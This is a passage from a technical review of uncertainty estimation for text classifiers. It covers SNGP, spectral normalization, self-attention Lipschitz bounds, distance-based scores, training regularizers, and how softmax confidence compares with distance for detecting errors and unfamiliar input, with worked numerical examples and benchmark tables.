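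The formal definition uses the average squared distance to the training examples. In the earlier example, with alarm requests centred at (−2, 0) and calendar requests at (2, 0), this average is 10 at either class centre but only 6 at the midpoint between them. A score based only on this average would therefore treat the most ambiguous texts as the most familiar. SNGP does not compute this average, and its class probabilities still compare the labels with one another.

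The even split can also be too cautious. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a longer paper on the same method, notes that an unfamiliar class may resemble a familiar one, as pickup trucks resemble trucks. An uneven prediction then makes sense, as it does when the film-review classifier receives reviews of kitchen appliances.

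### Feature collapse and the bi-Lipschitz condition

Training can make unfamiliar text undetectable from the features. In the two-class example, the height $b$ of a point $(a, b)$ has no effect on the classification, so a network that dropped $b$ would classify just as well. But it would map the far point (2, 6) onto (2, 0), the centre of the calendar class, and no score computed from the features could then tell the two points apart. This is called *feature collapse*. The usual training loss does not prevent it, because that loss measures only how well the network tells the known classes apart.

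Similarly, if the word "wake" is enough to identify alarm requests in the training data, a text model may give "what wakes a baby at night?" nearly the same features as "wake me at six".

The *bi-Lipschitz condition* rules out collapse by setting limits on how much the network may shrink or stretch distances. For some constants $0 < L_1 < L_2$ and every pair of inputs,

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2\, d(x, x')$$

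where $d$ is the distance between the inputs. With $L_1 = 0.5$, the points (2, 0) and (2, 6) must have features at least 3 apart. The upper limit keeps small changes small, which should help with cases like the film review that a classifier misread after someone changed one "this" to "that".

For the condition to be useful, $d$ has to reflect meaning. For sentences, Liu and colleagues mean semantic similarity, not the number of words that differ. But a network receives word vectors, and limits on its layers apply to every change in those vectors, whether or not the change affects meaning. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, a 2021 follow-up, acknowledges that distances between raw inputs may not be meaningful, but says that a network has some freedom, and an incentive, to learn features with more meaningful distances. The same freedom also allows the network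 to discard information that isn't needed for classification.

In 2022, Liu and colleagues called strict preservation of distance impossible and probably undesirable. Networks usually compress their inputs into fewer dimensions, which loses information, and very tight limits on a layer leave it little room to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore aimed to preserve distance approximately.

### Spectral normalization

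Many networks consist of *residual blocks*, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input instead of replacing it:

$$h(x) = x + g(x)$$

If the correction stretches distances by at most a factor $\alpha$ below one, it cannot cancel the input completely. By the triangle inequality,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le (1+\alpha)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Over $n$ blocks, the limits become $(1-\alpha)^n$ and $(1+\alpha)^n$, so the guarantee is weak for deep networks. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 12 blocks, distances could shrink by a factor of about 4,000 or grow by a factor of about 130. These limits are worst cases, and a trained network may stay well within them.

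A typical correction multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds a constant and applies an activation function that does not stretch distances. The correction can therefore stretch distances by at most the *spectral norm* of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ lengthens any vector. This norm equals the largest singular value of $W$. *Spectral normalization* limits the norm by dividing $W$ by an estimate of it.

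Computing singular values exactly at every training step would be slow, so the method estimates the largest one by *power iteration*. Starting from any vector $v$, it multiplies by $W$, rescales the result to length one, and multiplies by the transpose:

$$u = \frac{Wv}{\lVert Wv\rVert}, \qquad \hat\lambda = \lVert W^\top u\rVert, \qquad v_{\text{next}} = \frac{W^\top u}{\hat\lambda}$$

The matrix $W = \text{diag}(3, 1)$ stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is 3. Starting from $v = (1, 1)$, the first round gives $Wv = (3, 1)$, which rescales to $u = (0.949, 0.316)$. Multiplying $u$ by the transpose of $W$ gives $(2.846, 0.316)$, whose length, 2.86, is the first estimate of the norm. A second round gives 2.998. The estimate improves quickly because each round multiplies the ratio of $v$'s first coordinate to its second by nine, which turns $v$ towards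 the direction of greatest stretch.

Liu and colleagues found that one round per training step is enough, and *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes the same setting in its benchmark. Implementations usually keep $v$ for the next step, and because the weights change little between steps, the estimate keeps improving.

SNGP then applies the rule

$$W \leftarrow \begin{cases} c\,W/\hat\lambda & \text{if } \hat\lambda > c \\ W & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

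where the developer chooses the limit $c$. With $c = 1$ and an exact estimate, $\text{diag}(3, 1)$ becomes $\text{diag}(1, 1/3)$. No direction now stretches by more than one. But the smallest stretch is still a third of the largest, because the rule divides the whole matrix by a single number. If the original matrix were $\text{diag}(3, 0)$, normalization would give $\text{diag}(1, 0)$, and the second coordinate would still vanish.

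The protection against collapse therefore comes from the residual connection. Suppose a block's correction multiplies the input by $\text{diag}(-3, -1)$. Adding the input back gives $\text{diag}(-2, 0)$, so the block erases the second coordinate. Normalization with $c = 0.95$ changes the correction to about $\text{diag}(-0.95, -0.32)$ and the whole block to $\text{diag}(0.05, 0.68)$, which keeps both coordinates. In a layer without a residual connection, normalization limits stretching but doesn't prevent collapse.

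The experiments do not fully meet the theory's conditions. For the image network, a Wide ResNet, Liu and colleagues needed $c = 6$ to maintain accuracy, although the guarantee requires a stretch below one. They acknowledge that another mechanism may be involved. With BERT they used $c = 0.95$ but normalized only the pooler, a dense layer that processes the classification token's vector after the last transformer layer. They did not normalize the transformer layers because they judged that pretraining already preserves distances well and that further restrictions might harm predictions. The pooler has no residual connection, so the argument about residual blocks does not apply to it.

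### An output layer that loses confidence with distance

Features that preserve distance are not enough, because an ordinary final layer can become more confident far from the training data, as it did at (20, 0) in the two-class example. SNGP replaces this layer with an approximate *Gaussian process*, a model that predicts both a value and a variance for each input, based on how similar the input is to the training examples. It measures similarity by

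$$k(h, h') = \exp\left(-\tfrac12\lVert h-h'\rVert^2\right)$$

which is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of one and 0.01 at a distance of three. Far from all training texts, every similarity is close to zero, so the predicted class scores return to zero and the variance rises to its maximum.

For example, suppose 99 training texts share one feature vector, and the layer uses squared loss with a noise variance of one.

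| Distance from the training texts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score, as a share of the training target | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row and one column per training text, which for the 15,000 training utterances in CLINC150 means 225 million entries. SNGP avoids this with *random Fourier features*. It draws a matrix $R$ of standard normal numbers and a vector $r$ of random angles between 0 and $2\pi$, keeps both fixed, and computes $D$ new features:

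$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\;\cos(-Rh + r)$$

The inner product of two such vectors approximates the similarity $k$. This follows from the identity $2\cos A\cos B = \cos(A-B) + \cos(A+B)$. The sum term averages to zero over the random angles. The difference term depends only on $h - h'$, and its average over normal random numbers is exactly $\exp(-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2)$. With 1,024 random features, the matrix to invert has about one million entries, however many training texts there are.

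The score for class $k$ is now $\phi(h)^\top\beta_k$, and the network learns the weights $\beta_k$ together with its other layers in the usual way. During the last pass through the training data, SNGP also adds up a matrix for each class, which gives the variance:

$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_{i,k}(1-p_{i,k})\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad \text{var}_k(x) = \phi(h)^\top \Sigma_k\, \phi(h)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a training text to which the model gives a 50% probability, but only about 0.01 for one to which it gives 99%. Ambiguous training texts therefore reduce the variance around them about 25 times as much as clear ones do. Other things being equal, the variance will be *lower* where familiar texts are ambiguous, so variance alone would be a poor score for ranking errors.

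SNGP combines the variance with the class scores. The 2020 version draws ten sets of scores from the resulting normal distribution and averages their softmax probabilities. The 2022 version uses a formula instead, where $z$ is the vector of class scores and $\lambda$ is usually $\pi/8$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\text{var}(x)}}\right)$$

Suppose two intents have scores of 4 and 0. With no variance, the first gets a probability of 98%. With a variance of 10, which is possible once the developer rescales the similarity function, it gets 86%. If the scores are equal, both intents get 50% whatever the variance. So softmax response can rise either because a text is far away or because two labels are equally plausible.

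Liu and colleagues trained 12-layer residual networks on two artificial two-class problems, each with two input features and a separate group of unfamiliar points. Ensembles and dropout were uncertain mainly near the boundary between the classes and gave the unfamiliar points low uncertainty. With a Gaussian-process output layer but no spectral normalization, uncertainty still depended largely on closeness to the boundary. With both the layer and spectral normalization, the uncertainty resembled that of an exact Gaussian process on the raw inputs. This supports the claim that a good output layer can still give poor uncertainty estimates if the features have collapsed.

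For OOD detection on images, however, the 2020 paper did not use softmax response. It used the *Dempster–Shafer score*:

$$u_{\text{DS}}(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With two classes, class scores of (2, 2) and (0, 0) both give a softmax response of 0.5. The Dempster–Shafer score is 0.12 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so it distinguishes an ambiguous text that resembles the training data from one that doesn't. In the 2022 experiments, using this score raised SNGP's AUROC from 0.960 to 0.984 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. But because it gives familiar, ambiguous inputs a lower score, it may be worse at ranking errors. SNGP gets information about both ambiguity and familiarity from one network, but the best score to use may still depend on the task.

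### SNGP on requests to an assistant

For text, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on CLINC150 and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured calibration error on supported and unsupported requests together, and used AUROC to measure detection of the unsupported ones.

| Method | Accuracy on supported requests | Calibration error | AUROC for OOD detection | Milliseconds per sentence |
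|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 2.4% | 0.897 | 10.4 |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 3.7% | 0.922 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 95.9% | 7.5% | 0.941 | 18.9 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 1.4% | 0.969 | 17.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 96.1% | 2.1% | 0.938 | 85.6 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 97.5% | 1.3% | 0.964 | 84.5 |

SNGP detects unsupported requests about as well as the ensemble and takes a fifth of the time, but the ensemble is more accurate. On this dataset, each change alone improves detection but harms accuracy and calibration, while the two together improve detection further without harming either.

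It is less clear that better-preserved distances are the reason. Only the pooler layer was normalized. On images, the 2022 results show almost no benefit from normalization once the network has a Gaussian-process layer. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.964 without normalization and 0.960 with it. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, normalization raised it from 0.835 to 0.846, but results varied by about 0.02 between runs.

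The baseline for text also looks weak. Using plain softmax response, the RoBERTa classifier of Podolskiy and colleagues matched SNGP on CLINC150. The models and training settings differ, so SNGP may still help, but the gain from 0.897 to 0.969 may partly depend on the choice of starting model.

The measures in the table don't test how well SNGP ranks errors on supported requests, since good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking. The calibration error also includes unsupported requests, so it partly measures OOD detection.

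The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still counts SNGP among the strongest single-model methods. It also notes that networks trained from different starting weights can settle on different solutions, and that SNGP does not measure the uncertainty about which solution is right. An ensemble of SNGP networks can cover some of that uncertainty. In the 2022 paper, such an ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.973 on CLINC150 and reduced the calibration error to 0.9%.

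### Why the guarantee does not cover self-attention

Transformers have residual connections, but many of the corrections come from *self-attention*, in which each word's vector becomes a weighted average of all the vectors in the text. The weights depend on products of those vectors. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore does not hold for transformers in general, and they leave a remedy to future work.

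Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that standard self-attention has no upper limit on its stretch if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a text has three words, each represented by a single number: 0, $s$ and $-s$. Suppose also that all the attention weight matrices are 1, so their spectral norm is 1. If the first number changes slightly, its attention output changes by $(2s^2+1)/3$ times as much. This factor is 1 for $s = 1$ and 67 for $s = 10$, although the matrices are the same. Limiting the weight matrices therefore doesn't limit the stretch. Kim and colleagues propose a form of attention based on distances instead of products, which does limit it.

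Real transformers keep their word vectors within a certain range, so the stretch is finite in practice. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that for vectors of bounded size, the local stretch of self-attention is at most proportional to $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of words or word pieces. Measurements on text in BERT and GPT-2 showed slower growth, roughly as $n^{1/4}$. At that rate, a text 16 times as long would have about twice the stretch instead of four times. Inputs constructed to be difficult reached $\sqrt n$ growth.

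These results concern the upper limit, but feature collapse happens when the lower limit fails. The argument for residual blocks rules out collapse only if the stretch of each attention correction stays below one, and a limit that grows with the length of the text does not ensure this. The support for spectral normalization in text classifiers therefore comes from experiments.

### Mahalanobis distance with a normalized layer

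Vazhentsev and colleagues reason that a score based on closeness to the training data should benefit from features that preserve distance. They keep the ordinary softmax output for choosing labels and normalize the weight matrix of one linear layer in the classification head, the small set of layers on top of the transformer. At every training step, power iteration estimates the matrix's norm $\nu$, and the layer uses

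$$\tilde h(x) = \frac{W}{\nu}\,x + b$$

where $x$ now stands for the vector that enters the layer. After training, they compute the Mahalanobis distance from the vectors $\tilde h$. Unlike SNGP, this method always divides by the norm, so a matrix with a norm of 0.5 doubles in size. It needs only one pass through the network for each new text.

The effect of the normalization is less direct than it may seem. The Mahalanobis distance already adjusts for the spread of the features, so it does not change if an invertible matrix $A$ transforms all of them:

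$$(A\delta)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(A\delta) = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad \delta = h - \mu_c$$

Dividing a trained layer's weights by $\nu$ is such a transformation, so it changes no distances. Neither does the unequal stretch of $\text{diag}(1, 1/3)$. If normalization improves the score, it must do so by changing what the network learns during training.

Training could help distance rank errors by making the classes more compact. In the two-class example, the midpoint had a squared distance of 4, the same as that of an easy text on the outer side of a class. Suppose training reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 0.25 while the centres stay where they are. The squared distance of the midpoint then rises to 64, while a text 1.5 standard deviations from its own centre still has 2.25. Distance would then flag ambiguous texts as well as unfamiliar ones, provided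 the ambiguous texts stay between the classes. If training moves them into one of the clusters, their distances will be similar to those of the other texts there.

### Pulling classes together and pushing them apart

Training can also encourage this arrangement directly, through a penalty added to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Vazhentsev and colleagues warn that such penalties can make the classifier itself less accurate.

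Zhang and colleagues proposed one for text in *Mitigating Uncertainty in Document Classification* (2019). It comes from *metric learning*, a family of methods that train a model to place similar examples close together. Earlier work had measured uncertainty by comparing a new example with the whole training set, which Zhang and colleagues considered inefficient. The *metric regularizer* changes the features during training instead. As Vazhentsev and colleagues restate it, the distance between two feature vectors with $d$ entries is

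$$D(h_i, h_j) = \frac1d\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

and the penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_c\Big[\underbrace{\text{mean}_{\,i<j \in c}\; D(h_i,h_j)}_{\text{pull}} + \varepsilon\sum_{k\neq c}\underbrace{\text{mean}_{\,i\in c,\, j\in k}\,\max\big(0,\ \gamma - D(h_i,h_j)\big)}_{\text{push}}\Big]$$

The pull term is the average distance within a class. The push term, weighted by $\varepsilon$, penalizes texts from different classes only if they are closer than a margin $\gamma$.

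Suppose a batch has two alarm requests at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and two calendar requests at (2, 2) and (4, 2), with $\gamma = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The distance within each class is 4/2 = 2. The four distances between classes are 4, 10, 2 and 4. Their shortfalls from the margin are 1, 0, 3 and 1, so the push term averages 1.25. The penalty counts this term once for each class, giving 2 + 2 + 2.5 = 6.5. Moving the alarm request at (2, 0) to (1, 0) reduces the penalty to 4.25, because the request is then closer to its own class and further from the other.

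Both terms conflict with the bi-Lipschitz condition. The pull term is smallest when all texts of a class have identical features, but if differently worded alarm requests have identical features, no positive $L_1$ satisfies the condition. The information the network discards to make those features identical may also have distinguished an unsupported request from a genuine alarm request. The push term conflicts with the upper limit, because two texts that differ in one word may belong to different classes and so need features that are far apart.

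OOD detection can still work well when classes are compact. Podolskiy and colleagues found very tight clusters in fine-tuned RoBERTa and excellent detection of unsupported requests. Shrinking all features equally does not change the Mahalanobis distance. Detection depends on whether unfamiliar texts move towards the centre along with the familiar ones.

### Penalizing confident errors

The *confident error regularizer* from Xin and colleagues acts on the class probabilities, and affects the features only indirectly. A recent review of work on abstention in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their contribution as a way to improve confidence estimates without heavy computation. The penalty compares every pair of predictions in a batch and applies when a wrong prediction is more confident than a right one. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability for text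 $i$, and $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{i,j}\max(0,\; m_i - m_j)^2\;\mathbf 1[e_i > e_j]$$

where the last factor is 1 if prediction $i$ is wrong and prediction $j$ is right, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a batch has two wrong predictions, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.55, and two correct ones, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.60. Only one of the four pairs of a wrong and a correct prediction is in the wrong order, because the error at 0.90 has higher confidence than the correct prediction at 0.60. The penalty is the squared difference, 0.30² = 0.09, and it falls to 0.04 if the confidence in the error drops to 0.80.

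Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the penalty correctly in words, but their printed definition sets $e_i$ to 1 when the prediction matches the true label, which appears to be a misprint. With that definition, the penalty for the same batch would be 0.165, nearly all of it because the correct prediction, at 0.95, is more confident than the error, at 0.55. Training would then discourage the order the method is meant to produce.

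This regularizer penalizes the same pairs that the reversed pair proportion counts, so it trains the network on something close to the evaluation measure. However, the regularizer only works on batches that contain both right and wrong predictions. A large model fine-tuned on a small dataset may soon classify nearly all of its training texts correctly. The penalty is then almost always zero, even if the model still makes confident errors on new text.

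## Class probability as the one score for all errors

Developers who send doubtful texts to a person usually care about wrong labels, whatever caused them, so for them the fair test of an uncertainty score is how many it catches in total. Some researchers think the class probabilities do well enough on that test to make a second score or special training unnecessary. Softmax response also requires only the probabilities that the classifier already returns, while distance requires the training set, or at least the centres and covariance matrix computed from it.

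### Ranking by the chance of an error

Suppose a system accepts a text whose label has a 30% chance of being wrong and rejects another whose label has a 10% chance. Swapping the two would lower the expected number of errors by 0.2 without rejecting any more texts. The best rule therefore rejects the texts with the highest probability of error,

$$P_e(x) = 1 - P(Y = f(x) \mid x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted label and $Y$ the true one. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, derive the same rule from a statistical test that separates right from wrong predictions.

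The formula for the error probability $P_e$ does not include the cause of the error. A request that is equally likely to concern an alarm or the calendar has an error probability of 0.5. An unsupported request has an error probability of 1, because every available label is wrong. An accurate estimate of $P_e$ would therefore be the best score for any mixture of familiar and unfamiliar text. Softmax response estimates $P_e$ using the classifier's probabilities in place of the true ones.

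Granese and colleagues also derive limits on the true error probability. If $g$ is the sum of the squared class probabilities, then

$$1-\sqrt{g}-\Delta \;\le\; P_e(x) \;\le\; 1-g+\Delta, \qquad \Delta = 2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for this text are from the true ones and is zero if they agree. If a classifier gives two labels 90% and 10%, and these are the true probabilities, the limits are 9% and 18%. A divergence of just 0.01 moves each limit outward by 28 percentage points. Training should keep the average divergence small for text like the training data, but nothing ensures this for other text. The derivation therefore supports softmax response on familiar text, but experiments must test its value on unfamiliar text.

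### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the highest class probability as a baseline score for detecting unfamiliar text and for detecting errors on familiar text. Their text classifiers were small and predated the transformer. Most averaged word vectors or used a bag of words, which ignores word order. One of the classification tasks was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The table gives the AUROC for both kinds of detection.

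| Training text | Errors | Unfamiliar text | Detection of unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.82 | Product reviews | 0.95 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.82 | Snippets from professional film critics | 0.94 |
| 15 newsgroups | 0.89 | 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 |
| Reuters news, 6 subjects | 0.89 | 2 other subjects | 0.92 |
| Reuters news, 40 subjects | 0.91 | 12 other subjects | 0.95 |
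| Wall Street Journal (tagging) | 0.96 | Tweets | 0.80 |
| Wall Street Journal (tagging) | 0.96 | Weblogs | 0.61 |

In four of the seven rows, class probability detected unfamiliar text better than it detected errors. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that class probabilities are useful only for detecting errors, although the experiments did not include a distance score for comparison.

The probabilities were much less useful when taken literally as confidence levels. The sentiment classifier's average confidence in its wrong predictions was 74%, and the tagger's average confidence on words from weblogs was 93%. An image classifier trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. This overconfidence doesn't necessarily lower the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

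A speech experiment in the same paper shows where detecting errors conflicts with detecting unfamiliar input. A network that identified the speech sound in each short slice of a recording mislabelled 29.7% of the slices in ordinary recordings and 30.4% of those in distorted ones. Class probability was a weak detector of the distortion, with an AUROC of 0.70 for car noise, while an extra network trained on artificially noised examples reached 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel thought it could be important to detect unfamiliar input even when it barely raises the classifier's error rate. But for someone who only wants to catch errors, rejecting all the noisy recordings would have discarded about the same share of correct answers as rejecting ordinary ones. They also suggested using distance to improve on their baseline, since an example abnormally far from others of the same predicted class may be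 unfamiliar.

Error detection results are worse for transformers than in the old table. Granese and colleagues tested BERT on three sets of reviews and got these results with softmax response.

| Reviews | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | Correct predictions rejected when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, fashion | 85% | 0.87 | 50% |
| IMDb | 90% | 0.84 | 62% |
| Amazon, software | 73% | 0.67 | 87% |

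Computing the Mahalanobis distance requires training data, which was unavailable for these networks. Class probabilities have the practical advantage of not needing that data, but without it, it is unclear how familiar the reviews were to each classifier.

Their own score, $1-g$, did slightly better on IMDb, with an AUROC of 0.844 against 0.837. With only two labels, however, both scores depend only on the larger probability, so they must rank the reviews identically. The difference must therefore come from the computation, perhaps from rounding or the choice of thresholds.

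### Tests with several causes of failure

Researchers have usually tested scores for errors and scores for unfamiliar input separately. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that both groups of researchers claim to prevent a classifier's mistakes, so their scores should face the same test. They study image classifiers, and in one example a classifier trained to tell apes from bears sees a kind of ape missing from its training data. People can disagree about whether that picture is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier's answer is wrong. The paper proposes counting every wrong prediction as a failure and comparing scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve.

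The area also accounts for scores that change the classifier. In the earlier example of ten predictions, a perfect ranking of four errors had a worse area than an imperfect ranking of two, even though the perfect ranking had a higher AUROC.

Jaeger and colleagues found an example of this on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC than averaged dropout passes. But dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the lower, and therefore better, area under the risk-coverage curve (0.067 against 0.073). Traub and colleagues later criticized this area for overweighting confident errors, but their alternative also measures the classifier and the score together.

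The study used six image datasets. It included ordinary test images, corrupted images, new kinds of object within the known classes, and new classes. The table compares the areas for softmax response and Mahalanobis distance in vision transformers, the image counterpart of the transformers that classify text.

| Familiar images | Test images | Softmax response | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Same source | 0.014 | 0.021 |
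| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | New kinds of object in known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, new classes | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |
| House numbers | Digits left out of training | 0.147 | 0.124 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.053 | 0.049 |

Softmax response had the lower area in all twelve tests without new classes, while distance had the lower area in at least seven of the eleven tests with new classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that none of the published methods they tested beats softmax across a realistic range of failures. They also write that methods from OOD detection lose their advantage when the new classes resemble the old ones, and that the only exception is distance on house numbers. Their results seem more favourable to distance than this suggests, since it also did best when a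 CIFAR-100 classifier received CIFAR-10 images.

The researchers chose the learning rate and dropout separately for each score, so part of any difference in area between scores may come from the accuracy of the classifiers. In the tests with new classes, they removed the classifier's errors on familiar images to keep the focus on the new classes, so these tests do not represent a stream that contains both kinds of error. The proportions are also extreme. In the test of a CIFAR-100 classifier on house numbers, about three quarters of the remaining images were unfamiliar, so even a perfect ranking would have had an area of about 0.42.

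The theory behind separate scores is that errors on familiar images are mostly aleatoric and errors on new classes mostly epistemic. If so, the average entropy of the dropout passes should work better than their disagreement on familiar images, and worse on new classes. Another result was that average entropy was generally better on familiar images, but disagreement was not better on shifted ones. This counts against using dropout to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, though it does not test whether density separates them.

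Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding puts softmax response at a disadvantage. In the usual 32-bit format, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 becomes exactly 1. With two labels, this happens to every prediction whose log-odds exceed about 17, so they all tie. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for errors from 0.859 to 0.949 on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer. Dividing the class scores by a constant before applying softmax can also reduce the problem. Fine-tuned text transformers can be very confident too, so a comparison without either correction may understate how well softmax response works.

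The more recent image benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, from 2026, also favours the simple baseline for familiar input.

### Improving one task at the expense of the other

Experiments on images suggest that a better detector of unfamiliar input can be a worse detector of errors, which makes the choice between the views more important. They also suggest that even improving calibration can harm the ranking of errors.

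*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested several training methods known to improve calibration. *Mixup* trains on blends of two images and their labels. *Label smoothing* lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. *Focal loss* gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the calibration error from 4.1% to 3.0% but lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC to 0.819. Focal loss reduced the calibration error to 1.6% and left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.907. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drops in AUROC to lower confidence in correct predictions, which makes their confidence scores overlap more with those of the errors.

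With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, however, mixup slightly reduced the risk-coverage area, an improvement that apparently came from making the classifier more accurate. *Temperature scaling*, which divides all class scores by one number after training, had little effect on the ranking. With two labels it cannot change the ranking, because it preserves the order of the log-odds. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the broader conclusion and argues that proper calibration techniques can help detect errors in certain tasks.

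*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the finding to OOD detection. Several popular OOD detection methods worsened the ranking of errors, including some that change training and some that only compute a different score afterwards. The explanation is similar. These methods can make a classifier underconfident about familiar images it classifies correctly.

One of the scores they tested, the *energy score*, is closely related to the Dempster–Shafer score that SNGP used for unfamiliar images. Both depend only on $\sum_k e^{z_k}$, the sum of the exponentials of the class scores, so with the standard setting they rank inputs identically. Results from Granese and colleagues are consistent with the earlier suspicion that such a score ranks errors less well because it gives familiar but ambiguous inputs safe scores. For detecting errors on CIFAR-100, the energy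 score had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.869 for softmax response. On CIFAR-10, the values were 0.911 and 0.938.

Zhu and colleagues do not include the Mahalanobis distance in their list of harmful methods, so their finding applies to distance only by analogy. Their remedy keeps class probability as the score but changes the training to look for *flat minima*, sets of weights that can change slightly with hardly any effect on the loss. They report that this improves the detection of both errors and unfamiliar images. If that result carried over to text, class probability could detect both errors and unfamiliar text without any measure of distance.

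### A stream with both kinds of error

The proportion of unfamiliar text matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 texts arrive and the system can send 100 of them to a person. The classifier gets 5% of in-domain texts wrong, and every OOD text counts as an error because its true class is not one the classifier can predict.

The distance score catches 90% of the OOD texts, and the rest of its quota is a random selection of in-domain texts. Softmax response catches 40% of the OOD texts and two thirds of the in-domain errors, and the rest of its quota is texts that the classifier got right.

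| | 100 OOD texts | 10 OOD texts |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without rejection | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Distance rejects | 90 OOD, 10 random in-domain | 9 OOD, 91 random in-domain |
| Error rate left by distance | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Softmax response rejects | 40 OOD, 30 in-domain errors, 30 correct | 4 OOD, 33 in-domain errors, 63 correct |
| Error rate left by softmax response | 8.3% | 2.5% |

With 100 OOD texts, rejecting by distance leaves fewer errors than rejecting by softmax response. With 10, softmax response leaves half as many errors as distance, which does little better than rejecting nothing. If the catch rates stay the same, the two scores leave the same number of errors at about 58 OOD texts per thousand.

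The tie depends on the assumptions. Real distance scores would do better because they usually carry some information about in-domain errors. Softmax response would also do better, because it often catches far more than 40% of unfamiliar text on benchmarks such as CLINC150.

Which score is better also depends on how many of the unfamiliar texts the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the 100 OOD texts come from a new source but still belong to the old classes, and the classifier labels half of them correctly. If each score rejects correctly and incorrectly labeled OOD texts equally often, distance now leaves 5.5% errors and softmax response 5.0%. Softmax response is now the better score, although both scores reject the same numbers of texts as before.

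Granese and colleagues mixed misclassified CIFAR-10 images with scene photographs from another dataset, iSUN, and varied the share of unfamiliar images among those that the system should reject. The table gives the AUROC for separating all these images from correctly classified ones. ODIN, an OOD detection method, divides the class scores by a constant and may also alter the input slightly. In the first column it only divides the scores by 1.3, so it is nearly the same as softmax response.

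| Unfamiliar share of images to reject | Softmax response, scores divided by 1.3 | ODIN with its settings for OOD detection | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.946 | 0.896 | 0.924 |
| One third | 0.949 | 0.915 | 0.929 |
| One half | 0.954 | 0.935 | 0.936 |

Near-plain softmax is best in every row, but its lead shrinks as the share of unfamiliar images grows, as we would expect from the invented example. Granese and colleagues limit their recommendation to streams where unfamiliar input is not dominant.

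They also report an AUROC of only about 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance at all three proportions. This looks like a problem with the set-up, because with equal numbers of errors and unfamiliar images, a score that detected every unfamiliar image but was no better than chance on the errors would reach 0.75. The experiment is therefore informative about the scores that use the output layer but not about distance.

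### Confident errors on strange text

The chief objection to softmax response is that a classifier can be very confident about an input that is nothing like its training data. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, although they also aim to detect errors from the class probabilities.

Their answer is to learn which patterns of probability tend to accompany errors. The score adds up products of class probabilities, with a weight $d_{ij}$ for every pair of labels:

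$$u(x) = \sum_{i \ne j} d_{ij}\, p_i(x)\, p_j(x)$$

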